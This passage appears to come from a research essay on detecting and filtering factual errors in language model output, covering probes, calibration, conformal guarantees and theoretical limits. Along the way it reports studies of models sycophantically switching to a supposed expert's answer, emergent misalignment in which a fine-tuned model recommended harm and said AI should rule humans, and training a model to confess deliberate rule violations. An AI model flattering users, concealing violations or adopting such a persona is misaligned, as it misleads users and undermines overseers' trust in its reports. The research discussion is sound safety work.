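Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026), in *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*, come closer to such a test, and their results partly suggest the opposite. They collected true and false statements of several kinds, including definitions, empirical facts and facts about fictional worlds. They also included descriptions of right and wrong conduct, such as "I told the jury the correct information". In Llama-3.3-70B, a probe trained on any one kind worked well on the others, so a probe trained only on factual statements could also distinguish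 acceptable conduct from wrongdoing.

One interpretation is that the model represents truth and goodness partly as the same thing, perhaps as what a sensible speaker would endorse. But a calm sentence about lying to a jury describes wrongdoing without being toxic or sexual, so the result is evidence of overlap between truth and morality and provides little evidence about offensive output such as insults. Ying and colleagues also found that after they removed the shared directions, other directions remained that worked for one kind of statement and were nearly useless for the rest. A model can therefore hold both shared and separate information, and which a probe detects depends on its training examples.

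In 2025, Joglekar and colleagues at OpenAI trained a model to add a report to its answers admitting any misbehaviour. According to Yona and colleagues, the model learned to confess to deliberate violations, but this ability did not carry over to hallucinations. They argue that a model cannot report an error that it does not represent internally. A model has the information it needs to confess when it breaks a rule on purpose, but not when it has simply learned the wrong year for a bridge's construction.

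The confession study is good evidence that deliberate violations and ordinary errors need different methods, but not quite evidence that harm and falsehood do. A pharmacy's chatbot that follows an instruction to deny a pill's side effects states a falsehood and could in principle confess to it. The study separates what the model can detect about its own answer from what it cannot, and both groups include factual errors.

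A model's internal signals can differ between kinds of falsehood, even when each contradicts the model's own earlier answer. Ying and colleagues asked Llama-3.3-70B science and mathematics questions, then repeated them with a message from a supposed expert who preferred another answer. The model sometimes switched to the expert's answer. Truth probes trained on ordinary statements hardly detected these switches, with an AUROC of about 0.55, although a probe trained on every kind of example did well on all of them. The failure was smaller in the model before it was trained as a chat assistant, so that training seems to have made the internal signals for flattery less similar to those for other falsehoods.

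The best evidence against a separation between factual error and offensive output comes from training models on bad examples. In early 2025 Betley and colleagues trained GPT-4o to write insecure computer code without warning the user. Some of the model's answers on unrelated subjects then recommended harmful acts or declared that AI should rule over humans, an effect researchers call emergent misalignment. Later that year a team at OpenAI produced the same effect by training models on factually incorrect advice in narrow areas such as health or car maintenance.

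The OpenAI team compared the models' activations before and after this training and found a feature, or recurring pattern of activations, that they called a "toxic persona". In ordinary text, it was most active on the words of morally dubious characters. Strengthening the feature in a normal model produced the bad behaviour, and weakening it in a misaligned one reduced it. A plausible explanation is that the training text taught the model what sort of speaker gives such advice. In most stories, a character who recommends a dangerous dose is a villain, and villains tend to be hostile in other ways too.

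Anthropic's work on "persona vectors", also from 2025, found directions for several character traits, including evil, flattery and a tendency to hallucinate. Training data that strengthened one trait often strengthened others. For example, training on wrong answers to mathematics problems could make a model both more likely to invent facts and more malicious.

These experiments show that training can make a model both less truthful and more offensive through a common cause, but not that one detector would catch both kinds of output. The toxic persona feature indicates which character a model is imitating. A helpful, well-mannered model can write that a trial enrolled 214 patients instead of 412 without imitating a villain, so there is no reason to expect the feature to be active. If such a model made 500 factual errors and the feature was active in 10 of them, a filter that relied on the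 feature would catch at most 2 percent of the errors, however well it detected hostility.

The hallucination vector is closer to what a truth filter needs, but it represents a model's tendency to make up an answer when it lacks the information. It might flag a made-up answer, but it is unlikely to flag an outdated claim that the model learned as fact, such as that Francis is still pope. The fact that evil has a separate vector also fits the view that the two tendencies are distinct, even if the same training data can strengthen both.

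The internal evidence supports using separate detectors for factual error and offensiveness, each trained on its own labels. Both can read the same activations, so running both takes little more computation than running one. They may not be independent, however, since a truth probe trained mostly on polite true statements and rude false ones would learn to react to rudeness. A developer can test for this with statements that cover all four combinations of true or false and offensive or inoffensive. An accurate court quotation containing a slur should get about the same error score as an accurate summary of a council meeting, and an invented citation should get a much higher one.

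## What filtering out errors costs and what can be proved about it

A filter strict enough to block most false answers usually blocks many true ones too. How many it blocks depends on how well its error score ranks false answers above true ones, which is different from how closely the score's percentages match actual error rates.

### Calibration and discrimination

A confidence score is calibrated if it matches how often answers are right, so that 60 percent of the answers given 60 percent confidence are correct. Discrimination, which AUROC measures, is the ability to score right answers above wrong ones. Yona and colleagues point out that a score can be calibrated without discriminating at all. Suppose a model answers 1,000 questions, gets 600 right and gives every answer a confidence of 60 percent. The score is perfectly calibrated, but its AUROC is 0.5, and a filter that relies on it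 can only pass all 1,000 answers or block them all.

Suppose another score gives 90 percent to 500 of the answers, of which 450 are right, and 30 percent to the other 500, of which 150 are right. This score is also perfectly calibrated, and its AUROC is about 0.81. A filter that blocks the lower group removes 350 of the 400 errors but also blocks 150 right answers.

Calibration is easier to repair than discrimination. If answers that score 0.9 are right only 70 percent of the time, a developer can relabel 0.9 as 0.7. Relabelling leaves the order of the answers unchanged, so it does not improve discrimination. Calibration still matters when a company weighs harms, because a rule such as "block an accusation of rape if it has more than a 5 percent chance of being false" works only if accusations given a 5 percent chance of being false are false about 5 percent of the time.

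### What a lower error rate costs

To estimate how many right answers a filter loses when confidence scores discriminate poorly between right and wrong ones, Yona and colleagues simulated 25,000 answers, a quarter of them wrong. The scores for right and wrong answers overlapped about as much as those of real models, giving an AUROC of 0.71. The scores were almost perfectly calibrated, so that any loss would come from poor discrimination alone. Cutting wrong answers from 25 to 5 percent meant discarding 52 percent of the right ones. At an AUROC of 0.85 the loss was still about 28 percent, and it fell below 5 percent only at 0.95 or above.

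The 5 percent is a share of all questions, including those whose answers the filter blocks. For 1,000 questions, the results are as follows.

| AUROC | Right answers lost | Right answers shown | Wrong answers shown | Wrong share of answers shown |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No filter | 0 | 750 | 250 | 25% |
| 0.71 | 390 | 360 | 50 | 12% |
| 0.85 | 210 | 540 | 50 | 8% |
| 0.95 | Under 38 | Over 712 | 50 | Under 7% |

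With an AUROC of 0.71, a company could truthfully report that 5 percent of all answers, including those withheld, were wrong and shown to users, while one in eight of the answers users saw was wrong. Limiting errors to 5 percent of the answers shown would withhold far more right answers. In the simulation, the share of right answers that score above a threshold *t* is 1 − *t*^1.8, and the share of wrong answers is (1 − *t*)^1.3. The company would have to raise *t* to about 0.985, and users would then see about 20 of the 750 right answers and one wrong one.

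These are simulated scores, and two detectors with the same AUROC can discard different numbers of right answers at the same error rate if one of them makes more of its mistakes among the most confident answers. Yona and colleagues therefore want researchers to publish the whole curve of right answers kept against errors passed. The curve also helps readers spot a common overstatement, in which a developer raises the threshold and presents the drop in errors as a better detector. Raising the threshold only moves the system along the same curve, whereas a better detector keeps more right answers at the same error rate.

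The probes of Obeso and colleagues reached 0.95 on short trivia answers. Yona and colleagues are therefore too pessimistic about such answers when they consider that level far above anything reported for questions that depend on knowledge. It may be possible to filter out errors on short questions of a familiar kind without discarding many correct answers, but a public chatbot gets many other kinds of question.

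### Stating uncertainty instead of blocking

Yona and colleagues propose that models answer doubtful questions but word the answers to match their own uncertainty. If a filter blocks 1,000 answers that each have 60 percent confidence, users lose 600 right answers. If the model instead adds "I'm not sure" to each, users keep those 600 and are warned about the 400 wrong ones.

The proposal includes a measure of success called faithfulness, which compares the model's confidence in a claim with the claim's decisiveness. Confidence is the share of the model's repeated answers that do not contradict the claim. If seven of ten answers give 1913 as the year the Orsby Bridge opened, the confidence in 1913 is 0.7. Decisiveness is the probability a reader would assign to the claim based only on its wording. "The bridge opened in 1913" might have a decisiveness of 0.98, and "I think it opened in 1913,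 but I'm not certain" might have 0.7. The first sentence overstates the model's confidence by 0.28, and the second matches it. Faithfulness is 1 minus the average gap between confidence and decisiveness across all the claims in an answer.

Yona and colleagues report that leading models typically score between 0.5 and 0.7 on an adjusted version of this measure, where 0.5 means that a model's wording is unrelated to its confidence. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) give an example in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*. They asked DeepSeek-V3 for Adam Kalai's birthday three times and told it to answer only if it knew. It gave three different dates, all wrong, which was a clear sign of uncertainty, but none of the answers expressed any.

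Kalai and colleagues blame the tests that developers use to compare models. Most give one point for a right answer and nothing for either a wrong answer or "I don't know", so a guess can only help. Vempala, in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, a talk on the same research, proposes one point for a right answer, none for stated uncertainty and a penalty for an error. If the penalty is *k* points, a model with confidence *p* gains by answering only when

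*p* − *k*(1 − *p*) > 0, or equivalently *p* > *k* / (1 + *k*).

If a correct answer gains one point and a wrong answer loses three, guessing is worthwhile only above 75 percent confidence. The AA-Omniscience test already penalises errors, but its penalty equals its reward, so guessing is worthwhile whenever the model is more likely to be right than wrong.

Hedging does not help with errors that a model makes confidently. By this standard, a chatbot that gives the wrong year, 1931, ten times out of ten should state it firmly. Yona and colleagues call such errors "honest mistakes" and expect that only better knowledge will remove them. They also redefine hallucination as confident error, so a model that hedges more can hallucinate less without making fewer false statements. Hedging benefits users only if they notice it and treat hedged claims differently.

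Training a model to hedge is also difficult. An example that teaches it to answer "I don't know" becomes wrong once the model learns the fact. The training that turns a model into a chat assistant tends to make it overconfident. And a model might learn to hedge whenever a rare name appears, regardless of what it knows about that name.

Hedging suits only errors that do little harm. A company might worry that users prefer decisive answers, but Yona and colleagues reply that a model can express doubt about a single date or line of code and leave the rest of the answer alone. That works for dates but not for accusations, because a properly hedged sentence such as "Tobias Renwick may have been convicted of rape" could still ruin an innocent man.

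### Filtering with a guarantee

A company cannot promise a particular error rate with any of these methods. Mohri and Hashimoto (2024), in *Language Models with Conformal Factuality Guarantees*, show how to make such a promise using conformal prediction, a statistical technique that sets a threshold from past cases whose correct outcomes are known. Their filter deletes only the doubtful claims from an answer.

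The company first collects a calibration set of questions with the model's answers, splits each answer into claims, and has people check them. It also gives each claim a confidence score. Mohri and Hashimoto's best method has the model write five more answers and counts how many contain the claim. The chatbot's answer about the Orsby Bridge might get these scores:

| Claim | Confidence | Verdict |
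|---|---|---|
| Ines Varga designed the bridge. | 0.9 | True |
| It closed for repairs in March. | 0.8 | True |
| It opened in 1931. | 0.6 | False |
| It carries about 9,000 vehicles a day. | 0.5 | True |
| Varga designed the railway station. | 0.4 | Unverifiable |
| It has not reopened. | 0.3 | False |

For each calibration answer, the company finds the lowest threshold at which every remaining claim is true. In this example, the threshold is just above 0.6, the highest score of any false claim. The filter would keep only the first two claims and remove the correct traffic figure. The company treats unverifiable claims as false.

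The company then ranks the thresholds of all *n* calibration answers from lowest to highest. If it accepts a failure rate of α, it uses the threshold at rank

*k* = ⌈(*n* + 1)(1 − α)⌉,

where the brackets mean rounding up to a whole number. With 99 calibration answers and α = 0.1, the rank is 100 × 0.9 = 90. The filter deletes every claim in a new answer that scores below the 90th threshold.

This works because the new answer has a lowest safe threshold too, although nobody knows it. If the new question comes from the same pool as the other 99, its threshold is equally likely to take any of the 100 places in the combined ranking. In 90 of those places it is no higher than the 90th calibration value, and the filter then removes every false claim. In general, if no two thresholds are equal,

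1 − α ≤ P(no false claim remains) ≤ 1 − α + 1/(*n* + 1),

which in this example is between 90 and 91 percent. The method also needs a minimum of data. For a 10 percent failure rate the company needs at least nine calibration answers, because with eight the formula asks for a ninth threshold that does not exist.

The guarantee comes from the calibration set and does not depend on good confidence scores. It would hold even if the company assigned the scores at random, because an empty answer counts as a success, but the filter would then have to delete nearly everything. The better the scores separate correct claims from errors, the more text the filter can keep.

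The guarantee is also an average over questions. Suppose 900 of 1,000 questions are about bridges and 100 are about medicine. If 95 percent of the filtered bridge answers are free of false claims but only 45 percent of the medical ones are, the total is 855 + 45 = 900, which meets a 90 percent guarantee. The guarantee does not cover claims that are true but misleading, such as saying that the bridge closed without saying that it reopened.

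Mohri and Hashimoto tested the filter on GPT-4's answers to 50 questions from each of three datasets. They labelled the claims themselves because they had found many errors in the work of paid online annotators.

| Task | Improvement in share of answers with no false claim | Claims removed |
|---|---|---|
| Biographies | From about 25% to about 80% | About half |
| Questions typed into Google | About 15 percentage points | About a quarter |
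| Mathematics problems | About 15 percentage points | About a tenth |

One answer listed four men named John Estes. After filtering, only the blues guitarist Sleepy John Estes remained, with his years of birth and death. The answer was shorter but still useful, which was typical of the biographies.

When Mohri and Hashimoto repeatedly split each dataset into halves for calibration and testing, the average result was very close to the target. But with only 25 answers in each half, the results of individual splits had a standard deviation of about 9 percentage points. A company with a calibration set that small could aim for 90 percent and fall well short.

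### When new questions differ from old ones

The guarantee depends on an assumption called exchangeability. Roughly, the new question must be like the calibration questions in every respect that affects the scores, as if they had all been shuffled together. *Is Conformal Factuality for RAG-based LLMs Robust?* (2026) lists ordinary events that can break this assumption, including a change in how users phrase questions, a new answering model and a new program for splitting answers into claims, all of which could happen to a public chatbot within a month.

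The guarantee can fail even when the model and the questions stay the same. *Auditing Conformal Prediction for Language Models Under Inference-Time Model Shift* (2026) tested eight small models on four datasets. After calibration, it varied temperature, which controls how random a model's answers are, and quantization, which stores the model's numbers less precisely to save memory. Evaluations that used the same settings for calibration and testing substantially overstated how reliable the models would be when deployed with other settings. A company that compresses its model after calibration should therefore recalibrate its filter.

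One defence is to refuse questions that look unfamiliar. *SCP-NL2TL* (2026) describes a system that translates instructions into formal logic and sets aside any instruction whose numerical representation is far from those in a reference set. The designers can limit how often it sets aside ordinary instructions, but they acknowledge that no method working from finite data can detect every unusual one. Facts can also change while the questions stay the same, so the verdicts in the calibration set become outdated.

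### Getting more text for the same guarantee

Deleting claims one at a time works better for biographies than for arguments, where each step depends on earlier ones. In an example from *Conformal Language Model Reasoning with Coherent Factuality* (Rubin-Toles, Gambhir and colleagues, 2025), the older filter deleted the second step of an algebra solution and kept the third, which referred to it. Each remaining step was correct, but a reader could no longer follow the solution.

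Rubin-Toles and colleagues had GPT-4o generate a graph of which steps depend on which others. Their filter keeps a step only if it also keeps the steps that support it, and they calibrate it to a stricter standard that requires every step to follow from the ones before it. On mathematics problems, 90 percent of filtered answers met this standard, and the filter kept at least 80 percent of the original claims. The method depends on the accuracy of the graph that GPT-4o generates.

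Emmenegger, Olausson and colleagues (2026), in *Conformal Language Modeling via Posterior Sampling*, choose among whole answers instead of cutting pieces out of one. The model writes 20 answers to a question, and another model scores each claim on the assumption that the earlier claims are correct. An answer's score is the product of its claim scores, so three claims scored 0.9, 0.9 and 0.8 give 0.648. The system picks from the answers that score above a calibrated threshold. "I don't know" is always an option and counts as correct.

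In tests with Llama-3.3-70B, this method and Mohri and Hashimoto's older filter both met their targets. The older filter trimmed almost every answer, while the new method left answers to easy questions whole and declined to answer more of the hard ones. On mathematics problems, the older filter produced incomplete solutions at very high rates when the target share of answers without false claims was 60 percent or higher, and the new method did much better.

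The results on biographies were less clear. When the new method gave an answer, it was more complete and helpful than the older filter's trimmed one, but slightly less likely to be entirely true. Once refusals counted, a language model acting as judge preferred the older filter's answers. Emmenegger and colleagues had no human judges, so it is unclear whether users would rather lose part of an answer or sometimes get none. That may depend on the task, since a tourist might welcome a partial answer about a bridge while a student would have little use for a partial proof.

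### Learning from true statements alone

Conformal filters need people to label false claims, which is expensive. A company might avoid this expense by training a detector only on true text, such as a carefully edited encyclopedia. In *(Im)possibility of Automated Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models*, Karbasi, Sous and colleagues (2025) study an idealised version of this approach. They represent each way the world might be as a "language", meaning the set of statements that would be true in it. They assume that the collection of possible languages is countable, meaning that the languages can be numbered first, second, third and so on.

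An opponent secretly chooses one language as the truth and reveals its statements one at a time, in any order and possibly with repeats, so that every true statement eventually appears. The detector can check whether a statement belongs to any numbered language and whether the model would produce it. After each new statement, the detector guesses whether the model ever produces a falsehood. It succeeds "in the limit" if its guesses are all correct from some point on, even if it can never determine that it has reached that point.

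Karbasi and colleagues illustrate this with numbers instead of sentences. The first language contains all multiples of 1, the second all multiples of 2, the third all multiples of 3, and so on. Suppose the second language, the even numbers, is the true one. A model that produces only multiples of 4 never errs, although it leaves out many truths. A model that produces multiples of 3 does err, because some of them, such as 3 and 9, are odd.

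The main theorem is that a detector given only true statements can succeed exactly when a learner could identify the true language from the same statements. A learner that has identified the language can check the model's outputs against it one by one. Conversely, a learner with a working detector can identify the language by treating each candidate language as if it were a model. It discards candidates that lack a statement it has already seen, and it uses the detector to discard those that contain falsehoods. Eventually, the first candidate left on its list is the true language.

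Karbasi and colleagues remark that no detector exists for the collection of multiples, but this conflicts with the test for identifiability that they take from the computer scientist Dana Angluin. Each language in the collection consists of the multiples of some number, and that number is the smallest in the language. The opponent must eventually reveal it, and from then on a learner that always guesses the multiples of the smallest number seen so far will be right. The language can therefore be identified, so by their own theorem a detector exists.

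A slightly different collection does defeat every detector. Let the possible languages be {1}, {1, 2}, {1, 2, 3} and so on, plus the set of all positive whole numbers, and let the model produce every number. The opponent repeats 1 until the detector reports an error, which it must eventually do because the true language could be {1}. The opponent then repeats 2 until the detector reports another error, then does the same with 3, and so on. If at some stage the detector never reports another error, it fails on the finite set revealed so far. If it always reports another, the opponent reveals every number, so the model was never wrong, yet the detector reports errors infinitely often.

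True examples never rule out a larger set of truths. Angluin's test fails for many collections, so Karbasi and colleagues conclude that detecting errors from true statements alone is typically impossible.

Labelled false statements change the result. If the opponent reveals every possible statement with a correct label, a detector exists for every countable collection. It only has to check whether the model produces any statement labelled false. For example, if the true statements are the even numbers, the label "3 is false" lets the detector catch a model that produces multiples of 3.

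Karbasi and colleagues see this as support for training detectors on errors that experts have labelled. This support is weaker than it seems, because the detector in the proof never generalises. Its method is closer to looking facts up than to learning to recognise falsehoods. It needs somebody to label the exact statement that the model gets wrong, and a label on one false patient count provides no information about the next trial.

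The impossibility result is just as far from practice. It concerns detectors that must eventually be right in every possible case, so it doesn't rule out a filter that catches 90 percent of errors on ordinary questions. The detector also decides whether a model ever errs, while a filter must identify wrong answers in time to block them. The framework has no prompts and assumes that what is true never changes. Karbasi and colleagues leave open whether a detector could tell when the share of false outputs exceeds a limit, which would be more useful.

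Panigrahi, Wei and Zhang (2026), in *Hallucination Rates in Language Generation*, apply a similar relaxation to generating statements. Their generator may keep making errors forever as long as the errors become rare enough, for instance only at steps 10, 100, 1,000 and so on. They prove that such a generator can succeed on some uncountable collections where one that must eventually stop making errors cannot. The result does not cover detectors, but it is a reason to doubt that limits proved for perfect performance also apply to nearly perfect performance.

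### Why generating is at least as hard as judging

Kalai and colleagues prove a different kind of limit, which links how often a model errs to how well it can tell valid statements from errors. They imagine a test in which half the statements are valid ones drawn from the training text and half are errors chosen at random. The model's own probabilities serve as the classifier. A statement counts as valid if the model gives it a probability above 1/|*E*|, where |*E*| is the number of possible errors. Writing |*V*| for the number of valid statements, they show that

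generation error rate ≥ 2 × misclassification rate − |*V*|/|*E*| − δ.

The last term, δ, measures a kind of miscalibration. It is the difference between the total probability the model gives to the statements it classifies as valid and their share of the training text.

For example, each person has one right birthday and 364 wrong ones, so |*V*|/|*E*| is about 0.003. If a model misclassifies 20 percent of the statements in the test and δ is 0.01, the bound implies that it must produce errors at least 0.40 − 0.003 − 0.01, or about 39 percent, of the time. No pattern in the training text reveals the birthday of a person it never mentions, so misclassification is unavoidable for such people. A related result is that if 20 percent of birthdays appear exactly once in the training text, a model should get at least about 20 percent of birthdays wrong, even if the text contains no errors.

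The bound applies to base models, which have been trained to imitate text but not yet trained further to become assistants. A model that answers "I don't know" to everything makes no errors. This is consistent with the bound because such a model imitates the training text very badly, which makes δ large. An assistant can also be trained to decline to answer or to search the web, so the bound does not make errors inevitable in a finished product.

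The bound also implies that a base model that rarely errs must classify statements accurately in this test. If the two small terms stay the same, a model that errs 5 percent of the time misclassifies at most about 3 percent of the statements. This is only limited evidence that filters will work, because the test uses random errors, while a filter has to catch the model's own mistakes. The probes of Guo and colleagues detected those mistakes much less reliably than prepared falsehoods.

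### The price of a wrong block

Filters for offensive text usually catch more of their target than filters for factual errors do at the same false positive rate. On ToxiGen, whose politely worded hate is hard to detect, OpenAI's moderation service caught 67 percent of the hateful sentences and wrongly flagged 5.6 percent of the harmless ones. At that false positive rate, the filter in Yona and colleagues' simulation would catch about 25 percent of errors.

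Each wrong block by a truth filter also tends to lose the user more than one by an offence filter. If an offence filter wrongly blocks a joke, the user can ask for another, and if it blocks one rude word, the model can often say the same thing without it. If a truth filter wrongly removes the year a bridge opened, the user loses the information they wanted, and rewording can't restore it. The user also can't tell whether the filter classified the year as false or only doubtful. The difference disappears when an offence filter blocks accurate advice on sexual health, since the user then loses facts as well.

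A truth filter has less drastic options than blocking, however. The company can hedge a doubtful date or look it up, whereas an insult is still an insult after a warning is added. In the simulation with an AUROC of 0.71, the filter blocks 390 right answers and 200 wrong ones. Suppose the company instead sends those 590 answers to a verifier as accurate as GauntletScore, which kept 81.9 percent of supported claims and caught 77.2 percent of unsupported ones when it had the evidence. The verifier would restore about 319 right answers and let through about 46 wrong ones. Users would then see 679 right answers instead of 360, and the share of wrong answers would still be about 12 percent. This assumes that evidence exists for every answer and that the verifier does as well on these doubtful answers as it did on the benchmark.
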